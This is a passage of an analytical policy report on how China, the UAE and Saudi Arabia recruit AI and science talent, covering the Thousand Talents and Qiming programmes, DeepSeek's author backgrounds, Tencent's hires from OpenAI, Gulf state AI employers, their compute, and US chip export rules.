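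A malign programme has to meet two further tests. One concerns the sponsor. *Guidance on Identifying Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (2025), which Harvard wrote for its own researchers, lists the countries of concern as China, North Korea, Russia and Iran; the law also covers certain named institutions and programmes. The other test concerns what the recruit has to do in return. Any one of several conditions is enough, such as:

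- transferring intellectual property without authorisation
- recruiting other researchers into the programme
- hiding the post from a US employer or funding agency
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances
- doing work that substantially duplicates a US-funded project.

Researchers who apply for federal grants must certify that they do not belong to such a programme. The law therefore targets secrecy and divided loyalties, and does little to stop emigration. An engineer who resigned from OpenAI and openly took a full-time job in Shanghai would probably fall outside the definition. Few company engineers depend on federal research grants.

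The strongest argument for the US response concerns disclosure. Unless researchers report their other posts, a funding agency can't tell whether it is paying for the same work twice or whether a reviewer has a conflict of interest. ITIF goes further and calls economic espionage a significant aspect of the plan. Individual cases show that some recruits took files or concealed payments, but they don't show how many of the 7,600 did.

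The investigations may also have pushed some scientists towards China. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at US universities and reported in *PNAS* in 2023 that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. But thinking about leaving is much more common than leaving. In the follow-up of NeurIPS authors, 87 of 100 were still at US institutions after six years.

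More than 90 per cent of Chinese nationals who earned US science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. For more recent graduates, the share had fallen to about 83 per cent by 2023. The investigations could explain part of the fall, but China was also offering better jobs and research funding over the same period. Given the survey, the investigations probably drove some people away, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

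### Who accepted, and what they did next

The best evidence on the quality of recruits covers only the youth track. In January 2023 Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful …?* in *Science*. They compared scientists who accepted offers in the first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, with 73 who declined and stayed abroad. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* puts the number who accepted at 399, while Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists* puts it at 339.

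| Before a possible return | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Measured by publications, the recruits ranked around the top 15 per cent of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, while those who declined offers ranked around the top 10 per cent. The two groups differed much more in their jobs. Nearly everyone who declined was already on a university's faculty, whereas most of those who accepted worked in somebody else's laboratory.

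The comparison may understate how many of the best scientists the plan missed. A scientist could decline an award only after letting a Chinese employer apply for it, so someone with no interest in returning would not have appeared in either group.

Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist who had a similar education and early record but stayed in academia abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27 per cent more papers than their matches, and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. Adjusting for funding and team size reduced that ratio to 1.4, so the returnees' advantage came largely from having more money and more students. The advantage was greatest in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs both.

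Ash and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their preliminary study of youth-track recruits up to 2017. The recruits' output fell for about three years after they joined, then recovered enough to make up the loss, leaving no clear gain over six years. The two studies used different publication databases and comparison groups, which might explain some of the disagreement. In both studies, the recruits moved into leading their own teams.

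Existing members of a department that hired a youth-track scientist also each published about 0.6 more papers in the long run than comparable scientists elsewhere. Ash and colleagues think these members learned from the newcomers, because they didn't report more grants. The effect came from recruits with foreign doctorates, and it raised output in good journals but not in the top tenth. This gives some support to David Luan's view that a few experienced people can teach many others, although writing papers is very different from training a frontier model.

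### How many would have come anyway

Neither study shows how many of the 3,083 youth-track arrivals would not have come without the plan. The government never published the names behind more than 12,000 unsuccessful applications, so nobody outside it can check how many of those scientists moved to China anyway.

Many recruits might well have returned without the bonus. Each already had a Chinese employer that wanted them, and few had a faculty post to give up. If, for example, only a quarter came because of the award, the bonuses would have cost 2 million yuan (about $300,000) per additional recruit, four times the advertised amount.

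The research money could have mattered more than the bonus. A postdoctoral researcher in Boston who might wait years for a laboratory could have one in Hefei immediately, with start-up funds and plenty of students. Without the plan, some Chinese universities might have been unable to make that offer. If so, the plan created part of the appeal that seemed to come from the job itself.

The plan shows that a government can recruit many capable scientists in peacetime, especially if it gives them independence they lack abroad. The plan was much less successful with scientists who already had that independence. Today's leading AI engineers are closer to this second group, since they already have colleagues, computing power and very high pay. Independence is also far more expensive to provide in AI than in chemistry. The largest youth-track research grant was worth about $460,000, enough to buy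 slightly fewer than sixteen H100 chips in 2025, which is far too few to train a frontier model.

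## China's programmes since 2019 and their results in AI

The Chinese government kept recruiting scientists abroad after it stopped publicising the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018. About two years later it had a replacement for the plan, with larger bonuses and almost no public record. Over the same period Chinese companies began to train competitive AI models, so an engineer could find frontier work in Beijing or Shenzhen without state help. There is a fair amount of evidence about the new schemes and some about the companies' hires, but very little about whether the schemes led to the hires.

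### Qiming

The main replacement is Qiming ("Enlightenment"), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a 2023 Reuters investigation, which appeared in the South China Morning Post as *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs*. Reuters reviewed more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023 and spoke to three people familiar with the programme. They described home-purchase subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, which were at least three times the size of those under the Thousand Talents Plan.

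Qiming does not publish the names of its recruits, and central government websites do not mention it. The sources told Reuters that this was because some of the fields it covers, such as semiconductors, are "sensitive" or "classified". Secrecy presumably also makes recruits harder for US investigators to find. Because nobody outside the government has a list of recipients, economists cannot study them as they studied those of the Thousand Talents youth track. Reuters found one recipient on a university website, a chip researcher with degrees from Nottingham and Hong Kong, although one source said that most successful applicants had studied at top US universities.

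Private recruiters do some of the searching. Reuters found more than a dozen advertisements on LinkedIn and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. One was for people under 40 with a doctorate from a well-known university and experience overseas. A headhunting firm in Hangzhou wanted help finding 5,000 overseas researchers for Chinese companies, and said each researcher could get up to 15 million yuan ($2.1 million). It promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. These were a headhunter's promises, and the state may have paid much less.

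Employers also have a financial reason to nominate people. Under a 2021 directive, the city of Huzhou and its districts pay an employer up to 1.5 million yuan if Qiming accepts the employer's candidate. The payment doesn't depend on whether the candidate would have come anyway, so an employer could collect it for someone it had already persuaded to come.

Thousands of people have applied to Qiming, but Reuters could not determine how many it had recruited. The clearest local figure comes from Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang province. In October 2022 it reported more than 200 applicants for talent programmes, mainly Qiming, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned to China. The two figures come from different years, so they don't give a success rate, but they suggest that winning an award does not always lead to a move.

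Reuters' sources gave several reasons for the reluctance. Chinese chip experts abroad worried about politics at home, programmes losing government support, and joining an industry that lagged behind its foreign rivals. Those with foreign citizenship or residence also feared US investigations. Some instead took jobs at Chinese chip companies' overseas operations, which one source considered safer.

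Most of this concerns chips, and it dates from before DeepSeek's breakthrough models. The political worries probably apply to AI engineers too, but the worry about joining a laggard applies much less, since the best Chinese AI models are now only months behind the American ones.

### City and district schemes

Provinces and cities add their own money. Zhejiang launched the Kunpeng Plan in 2019 to attract 200 technology experts in five years, and had recruited 48 by June 2022. The city of Wenzhou says it will invest up to 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in each Kunpeng recruit, including a personal reward, start-up funding and housing. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 900 H100 chips, enough for a useful research cluster but not a frontier one. Awards of that size must be rare or spread over many years, because in 2022 the Party department that handles talent in Wenzhou assigned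 85 million yuan to Kunpeng and similar programmes combined, less than half of one maximum package.

Many local offers are far smaller. Hongkou, a district of Shanghai, opened a round of grants in January 2026, and the Shanghai government's *Hongkou launches funding for elite and young international talent* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Recipient | Main conditions | One-time grant |
|---|---|---|
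| Top international talent | A Nobel Prize, Turing Award, Academy Award or similar standing; arrived in China since January 2023; contract of three years or more | up to 1 million yuan ($143,580) |
| Young overseas talent | Science or technology doctorate since January 2023 from a foreign university in the world's top 200; born in 1986 or later; full-time contract of three years or more | 50,000 yuan (about $7,200) |
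| Employer | Based in the district and has hired someone from either group | 50,000 yuan per recruit, up to 200,000 a year |

The grants to individuals are before income tax, and the smaller one is about what Anthropic spends on an average employee in two days. Applicants must already have signed a contract, and someone who moved to Shanghai in early 2023 could apply three years later, so the money often goes to people who have already moved. It might persuade a returning scientist to work in Hongkou instead of a neighbouring district, but it is very unlikely to persuade anyone to leave San Francisco.

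Other cities may pay more. Strider, a company that sells security intelligence, says in its blog post *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* that Shenzhen offers qualified returnees more than $700,000 in subsidies, as well as tax breaks. Even this would only supplement an AI engineer's pay, and the engineer would still need an employer with enough compute.

### The K visa and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Qiming mainly attracts people who already have ties to China. The K visa was supposed to make the country more open to everyone else. Premier Li Qiang signed the decree creating it, and it was due to take effect on 1 October 2025, according to China Daily's *China rolls out new visa type for young science talent* (2025). The visa is for young foreigners in science and technology who hold at least a bachelor's degree, as officials explained in the Shanghai government's *K visa launched to attract STEM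 talent* (2025). Applicants must have graduated from a "renowned" university or research institution, in China or abroad, or work at one. Unlike most Chinese visas, it requires no employer or host, according to Times Higher Education's *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists*.

The K visa does not give its holder the right to work. Wilde (2025), in *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?*, compares it to the permits that let graduates stay in a country while they look for work; a holder who found a job would need to switch to a work visa. In late December 2025, nearly three months after the official start, China's visa application centres still did not list the visa, and embassies had published no procedures. China had also been slow to introduce the R visa for highly skilled foreigners, announcing it in 2013 and issuing workable rules only in 2017. Wilde thinks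 a hostile public debate, while millions of Chinese graduates were struggling to find work, may have made officials cautious about the K visa.

The K visa would do little for frontier AI recruitment even if it worked. An experienced engineer from OpenAI or Google DeepMind can easily get a job offer and then use an ordinary work visa or the R visa. The K visa would matter more to a new graduate from Lagos or Jakarta who wanted to go to China without a job offer.

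Leaving China may also have become harder. New entry and exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026 and treat the outflow of expertise, technology and data as a national security matter, according to *China will tighten its entry and exit rules effective September 15, 2026*, by Buch Dein Visum. This source is a visa agency, so its reading of the rules needs some caution. If officials applied the rules to AI engineers, China would keep more of its engineers, but emigrants might hesitate to return if they could not easily leave again.

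Strider reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's statement of economic priorities for 2026 to 2030, proposes a "high-tech talent immigration system" and a "world-class talent engine" that would offer leading foreign-based experts research autonomy, competitive pay and good working conditions. Strider also describes a "New Thousand Talents Program", in which the city of Beijing would recruit 1,000 top scientists in AI and several other fields, mostly from the United States and Europe.

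Both the immigration system and the Beijing programme should count as unconfirmed until someone checks them against the Chinese documents. Strider has a reason to present the plan as alarming, because its customers worry about this kind of recruitment. The Beijing programme's supposed name is also a reason for doubt, since it would be odd for a government that removed the Thousand Talents Plan from its websites, and kept the replacement off them, to risk reviving the name. Strider's explanation is that a city programme attracts less attention than a national one.

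### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

The most detailed evidence on whether frontier AI in China depends on people from abroad comes from one company, DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to look up where the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers had worked or studied. They repeated the analysis in June 2026 for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, after DeepSeek had published two more papers.

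| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 | 80 |

More than half of the authors seem to have built their whole careers in China. Of the 49 in the 2025 study who had gone to the United States, 31 had a US affiliation for just one year.

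People with foreign experience were more prominent in the core of the company. Of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers, only ten had careers entirely within China. The full author list also includes people who did not build the models. The DeepSeek-V3 paper has 197 authors, of whom 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance. A company might well hire such people locally regardless of its engineering talent, so the overall 53.5 per cent probably understates how much the research team drew on experience abroad.

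Zegart and Johnston also found that 70.3 per cent of the internationally mobile authors had ended up in China. They treat this as a sign that the United States is failing to keep the people it trains. But their study began with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so most were bound to be in China. A Tsinghua graduate who moved to California and stayed at Google would not be in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang studied Chinese researchers already at US institutions and found that most had stayed.

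The affiliation records also contain some strange entries. The US institutions in the 2025 study include Pfizer, FuelCell Energy and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely places for language-model engineers to have trained. OpenAlex may have confused some authors with other researchers of the same name, which would add false foreign experience and make the share who never left China look too low. It can also miss a master's degree or a job abroad that produced no publication, which would make the share look too high. The data therefore don't support a figure more precise than "about half".

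Even so, the Chinese state's largest contribution to DeepSeek was probably education. Of the 211 authors Zegart and Johnston could find in OpenAlex in 2025, 53 had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its affiliated institutes, and others came through Peking University and Tsinghua. Zegart and Johnston call one common path, from China to the United States and back, a "state-aligned mobility model". But their study has no data on recruitment awards, and people who spend a year abroad often go home without anyone paying them to.

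### From OpenAI to Tencent

The best-known recent move from a US frontier company is Yao Shunyu's. He studied at Tsinghua and Princeton and joined OpenAI in 2024. In December 2025, Tencent named him chief AI scientist and put him in charge of its new departments for AI infrastructure and large language models, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026).

Press reports attribute the hire to Tencent and don't mention a state award, though one could exist because Qiming is secretive. Money may have been a major reason for his move. Chinese media speculated that his package was worth more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million), but Tencent called the figure a rumour, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*. Tencent also gave him two departments to run, about eighteen months after he joined OpenAI as a researcher. The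 Thousand Talents Plan had similarly attracted young scientists by giving them their own laboratories.

Access to compute probably doesn't explain Yao's move to Tencent. Yu (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*, reported his remarks at a Beijing conference a few weeks after the appointment. Yao said it felt "great to be back in China" and thought a Chinese company could join the global top tier within three to five years. But he listed access to chips among the main obstacles, along with an immature market for business software and too little appetite for risk. He still thought OpenAI was the most likely source of the next fundamental advance. Nothing in these remarks suggests that conditions in the United States drove him out.

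Yonglong Tian followed Yao to Tencent in July 2026, after working at Google Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By September he was head of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, and reported directly to Yao, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). Tencent had just merged its language and multimodal teams under Yao, so it had a senior post to fill. Neither Tian's salary nor his reasons for joining are public, but he may have come partly to work for another former OpenAI researcher.

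Tencent has hired far more people from its Chinese rivals. In the year to late 2026, nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's foundation models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The article also describes one of them, Feng Jiashi, as head of Tencent's multimodal team, so either the job has changed hands since September or Tencent has more than one such team.

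The top specialists in this market earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, at least four times the typical one-off Qiming bonus. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews said that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford heavy spending on pre-training. An engineer who wants to keep training frontier models in China therefore has about a dozen possible employers, and any of them would probably pay more than the ministry.

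Conditions in the United States may matter more to Chinese researchers in general than they seem to have mattered to Yao. Some returnees have cited possibly biased enforcement of US espionage laws as a reason for leaving, according to CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*. Strider reports a LinkedIn survey in which 59 per cent of Chinese doctoral students overseas planned to return after graduating, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Opinion rarely shifts that far in a year, so a change in who answered could explain part of the rise. The respondents were also students, who have much less to give up than someone with OpenAI shares.

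### Does China still need recruits from abroad?

China attracts few foreign AI researchers. According to Carnegie Endowment figures, nearly all the leading AI researchers who work there are of Chinese origin, and 197 of the 201 DeepSeek authors with known careers had a Chinese affiliation at some point. China may recruit foreigners badly because of language, politics and a bureaucracy that could not get a new visa working on time, or it may have little need of them because its universities produce enough good engineers.

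These figures fit both explanations, because a company that never tries to hire foreigners ends up with as few as one that tries and fails. Records of rejected offers would help, but companies do not publish them. The K visa's slow start may likewise reflect either incompetence or a view among officials that admitting foreign graduates was not urgent while Chinese graduates were out of work.

The second reading is more persuasive for ordinary engineers. About half of the team that built DeepSeek's models had never left China, and Tencent could find 30 experienced specialists at a single domestic competitor. It is less persuasive for leaders, since Tencent gave its most important AI job to someone from OpenAI and most of DeepSeek's core authors appear to have spent some time abroad. China still draws on its emigrants for these positions, and stronger ones seem to be returning. SCCEI counted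 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, across all the natural sciences. Over roughly the same period, the strongest Chinese scientists in the United States became about 3 percentage points more likely to return than weaker ones.

The Chinese state helped create this appeal by funding universities and laboratories for decades. Its recruitment bonuses probably mattered much less to the recent moves in AI. Tencent could offer Yao a large team and, very likely, more money than Qiming pays, but it could not offer a plentiful supply of advanced chips, and a signing bonus would not provide one either.

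## State-owned AI employers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have few emigrants who have trained frontier models, so a return programme like China's would recruit few engineers. Their governments instead own or fund companies, universities and institutes that hire foreign specialists. The governments also pay for the chips and issue the residence permits.

A state employer can offer a job, compute and the right to live in the country together. An institute in Abu Dhabi can hire someone directly, whereas Chinese universities had to wait for a central panel to approve an award. But the recruit then depends heavily on the government. If it runs short of money or changes its plans, the job and the compute may disappear together, and few other employers in the country could use the same skills.

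A small circle of officials controls Abu Dhabi's state-owned AI employers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the emirate's main AI company, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He also chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs the board of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), sits on the same council, according to AAP's *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think*.

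Neither country taxes salaries, so a Gulf offer is worth more than the same salary in London. US citizens and green-card holders gain less, because they owe US tax on their worldwide income, apart from roughly the first $130,000 they earn abroad. The tax advantage should appeal most to someone like an Indian engineer in California on a temporary visa, who already lives outside India and would owe the US much less after leaving.

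### Abu Dhabi's three employers

MBZUAI opened in 2020 as a graduate university devoted to AI, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI fellowship to build UAE's homegrown AI researchers*. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Park (2025), in *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MBZUAI launch international collaboration*, names two of his senior colleagues: Sami Haddadin, who came from the Technical University of Munich, and Le Song, who had taught at Georgia Tech. All three are accomplished academics, but none became known for training frontier models at a company such as OpenAI.

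The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a government research centre that works on AI as well as fields such as cryptography and robotics. It built the Falcon models, which in 2023 were among the best that anyone could download and use. Several of the developers came through LightOn, a Paris company that worked with TII on the project. TII's later Falcon models have been much smaller, and MBZUAI now builds the UAE's largest models.

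G42 builds and rents out data centres and sells AI services. Its backers include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. G42 worked with MBZUAI on Jais, an Arabic model, and on K2 Think, a model for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Employer | Released | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 180 billion | From scratch |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
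| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | December 2025 | 70 billion | From scratch |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI | January 2026 | 70 billion | K2-V2 |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | September 2026 | up to 375 billion | From scratch |

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Falcon 180B trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) reports 12.25 trillion tokens for its main run, or about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both runs used more compute than DeepSeek-V3's and several times the maximum in MIRI's draft treaty. The UAE therefore has people who can manage a large training run, though not one on the scale of the leading US companies. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

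The models have improved quickly from a low starting point. When MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, they said it led all open-source models in mathematics. The model was built on a Chinese one, and researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed the result, partly because some test problems had appeared in the training data. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the second version the institute's first "fully sovereign" reasoning model. Its base model, K2-V2, beat a Qwen model that was 15 months old at the time and came close to one that was about eight months old.

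*K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that the six K2 Horizon models match or beat strong open models of similar size at coding and at working as agents. The largest scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, 30 points above its predecessor (24/7 Wall St., *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free*, 2026). That is a big gain for one generation, but competing with open models of the same size is a much lower bar than matching OpenAI or Anthropic. In an interview published four days after the release, the head of Saudi Arabia's main AI company said he didn't think anybody in the region had yet built a state-of-the-art frontier model, and although he runs a rival, the K2 results don't contradict him.

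MBZUAI seems to have made up for some missing experience by reading others' published work. The K2 team chose the learning rate for K2-V2, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, partly by looking at Meta's Llama 3. During the main run, the team noticed that progress stalled once the rate fell below 1 per cent of its peak, so they changed the schedule to keep the rate at 1 per cent of its peak. David Luan said experienced engineers carry this sort of lesson with them. MBZUAI published this lesson along with the training data, and has since released the code, training logs and intermediate copies for K2 Horizon too.

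This openness may help recruitment, since an academic who joins MBZUAI can keep publishing while working on models larger than most universities can afford. But it also gives away much of what the state has paid for, because anyone can now study how MBZUAI builds its models without hiring its staff.

### Residence for those who move

The UAE's golden visa is a renewable residence permit for five or ten years. The UAE Government's *Golden visa* page lists AI among the engineering and science subjects that qualify for the ten-year version. Specialists in these subjects need a certified bachelor's or master's degree and a work contract. Scientists can apply through a separate route, for which they need a recommendation from the Emirates Council of Scientists or a national medal for scientific excellence.

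Holders do not need a sponsor. They can bring a spouse and children of any age, and can spend more than six months outside the country without losing the permit. Successful applicants from abroad first receive a six-month visa to enter and settle.

The permit generally comes after the job offer. Invest in Dubai's *Residency visa for specialist talent* lists a UAE employment contract among the requirements, along with work in a field the government considers a priority. The permit's main value to a frontier engineer may be that it does not depend on a sponsor, so someone who falls out with a state employer should be able to stay in the country while looking for other work.

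*UAE launches new AI specialists visa and expands humanitarian permit* (Al Shouk, 2025) reported that the UAE's immigration authority, ICP, announced the newer "AI specialist visa" on 29 September 2025. ICP describes it as an entry visa for one or more visits within a set period. Applicants need a letter from a host organisation that focuses on technology. A researcher from Toronto could use it to spend a few weeks with a team in Abu Dhabi, but would need a different permit to settle there.

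### Offices for those who will not move

Some specialists will not move to the Gulf on any terms, because of a partner's job, children at school or colleagues they don't want to leave. A state can still hire them by opening an office where they live. In May 2025, MBZUAI launched its Institute of Foundation Models with a new laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, alongside sites already announced in Paris and Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2025). Xing said that Silicon Valley gave the university access to "a talent pool that understands how to scale research".

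An engineer who leaves Google for the Sunnyvale laboratory doesn't have to sell a house or apply for a visa. They also take less career risk, since they can return to an American company without moving. The location cheaply removes obstacles that higher pay does little to overcome. However, the state loses its tax advantage, because a salary in Sunnyvale is subject to Californian and federal tax. It also has to compete with OpenAI and Google where they are based, and its staff there remain under US law, including any future US restriction on training.

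MBZUAI can hire an experienced engineer in California without anyone moving, so recruits like these do not appear in migration figures. The skill may also stay in California when the engineer leaves MBZUAI. To build expertise in Abu Dhabi, the university has to bring these recruits together with local staff often enough for the staff to learn from them. Neither the university's launch announcement nor the Institute of Foundation Models' description of itself gives staff numbers for the three sites, so it is hard to judge how much of the work takes place in the UAE.

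MBZUAI also pays for research by people who remain at other institutions. Park describes a five-year agreement under which it supports joint projects with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each project has one leader from each institution, and the results can be published. This gives MBZUAI access to good researchers for much less than it would cost to employ them, but the UAE team probably learns less about running a large training job from working on a joint paper than it would from working beside an experienced engineer.

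### Saudi Arabia: KAUST and Humain

Saudi Arabia's older recruiter is the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), which opened in 2009. It guarantees its professors research money, so they spend less time applying for grants. In 2021 it hired Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks, to lead its AI programme. He kept his position at a research institute in Switzerland. KAUST appeals to academics much as China's youth track did, by giving them the means to run a laboratory, but it has not produced a frontier language model.

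Foreign recruits can apply for Premium Residency, the Saudi counterpart to the golden visa. Since January 2024 it has included a five-year "special talent" category, which covers researchers and costs 4,000 riyals (about $1,070). Holders need no Saudi sponsor and can bring their families.

Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the Public Investment Fund, the country's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, set up in May 2025. Its chief executive is Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American who previously ran the technology arm of the state oil company, Aramco. Humain develops Allam, an Arabic-first language model. In *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026), Amin said that a frontier model requires large amounts of compute and researchers with deep know-how, and that Humain was short of both. Training Allam took about 4,000 chips, while OpenAI, he said, has hundreds of thousands. If Humain's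 chips were H100s running at about 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is typical of real training runs, they could still reach the training compute maximum in MIRI's draft in about a week.

Humain has tried to get around the shortage of researchers by working with other companies. Amin said that Reflection AI, a US start-up, was teaching his staff to tune and improve Allam. Humain also plans to sell access to open models, including those of the French company Mistral, and has built a platform on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Amin calls open models his short-term answer to the risk of a foreign government cutting off access to the best closed ones. A company that relies on other companies' models needs engineers who can adapt and run them, but far fewer who can train one from scratch.

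Saudi Arabia as a whole seems to be short of deep AI expertise. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, told Arab News (*How Saudi Arabia plans to turn AI into an economic growth engine*, 2026) that the kingdom had made more progress in training its workforce than many observers recognised. But he thought its critical challenge was to turn basic AI literacy into deep technical skill.

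The state has also become less willing to fund everything itself. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reported in September that the Public Investment Fund wants the companies it owns to draw less money from it. Humain has begun preparing to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and wants to raise $2.5 billion for new data centres. Amin told Martin he wanted 70 per cent of the company's financing to come from outside, and said the investment firm Blackstone had committed $3 billion. A recruit might find such a company more stable than one that depends on a single fund. But outside lenders will ask who will rent the data centres, and a research team that loses money for years may be harder to justify to them than to a government.

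Humain is also using its investments to bring AI work to the kingdom. Amin said that its planned venture fund, originally set at $10 billion, would invest only in companies that agreed to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or establish a workforce in the country. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". The condition could bring whole teams to Riyadh, but it is weaker as a way of recruiting engineers because companies can meet it by renting Saudi servers without moving anyone, which would usually be cheaper and easier.

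### Announced and running compute

Both countries have announced far more data-centre capacity than they have built. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt phase. G42 leads the project with American partners, including OpenAI in the first phase, Stargate UAE. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that by December 2026 builders had finished two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts. The site was only entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The campus therefore had 4 per cent of its planned capacity built and none in normal service.

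| | Running | Built but in commissioning | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | about 550 MW, all data centres (estimate) | 200 MW at the UAE–US campus | 5,000 MW across the whole campus project |
| Saudi Arabia | 467 MW, all data centres (early 2026) | no figure available | 1,900 MW of Humain AI capacity by 2030, over 6,000 MW by 2034 |

The Saudi figure for running capacity is an official one reported by Hancock. The UAE figure is the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's estimate of around 50 watts per person multiplied by a population of about 11 million. Both cover every type of data centre, and much of that capacity probably runs websites, banking systems and ordinary office software. A prospective recruit therefore can't use either figure to work out how many AI chips are available for training.

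The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could power about 100,000 advanced chips, at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. That is 25 times as many as Humain used for Allam, but most of them may never be available to MBZUAI's researchers. Larry Ellison of Oracle, another partner, has described the first phase as a way to connect UAE government agencies and businesses to the most advanced models. Running models for these customers uses chips that could otherwise train new ones. Amin likewise said that Humain sells all its capacity before it is in place. A state employer can offer recruits compute only if its owner is willing to give up the income from selling it to customers.

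The Saudi plans are also less firm than they appear in the table. Amin spoke to Martin of building towards 3 gigawatts at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, or $33 billion to $36 billion in total. Alvarez & Marsal's estimate of the cost of the kingdom's AI and cloud expansion by 2030 assumes that companies will deliver only about half of the capacity they have announced.

### What the United States allows

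The United States decides how many advanced chips either country can get, since American companies design nearly all of them. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times. The detailed terms are in a US export rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, which the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out. It allows these groups to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

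- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- eight named American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and their subsidiaries
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.

State-owned companies do not qualify as government agencies, nor do organisations that receive government grants or contracts. Neither MBZUAI nor TII is named on the list. TII may count as part of the government, but MBZUAI could easily be excluded. A ministry could not import chips and hand them to an unapproved institute, because every end user needs approval. The institutes that employ the researchers may therefore need individual licences or an arrangement with an approved company.

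G42 will have to reapply to keep its approval unless it becomes a US company by April 2027. Hancock reported that its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale would end state control of the UAE's largest AI employer and give the government less say over whom it hires and what they work on.

Saudi Arabia has not received the same status, so Humain still needs US permission to buy chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Soliman thinks Humain is looking for outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

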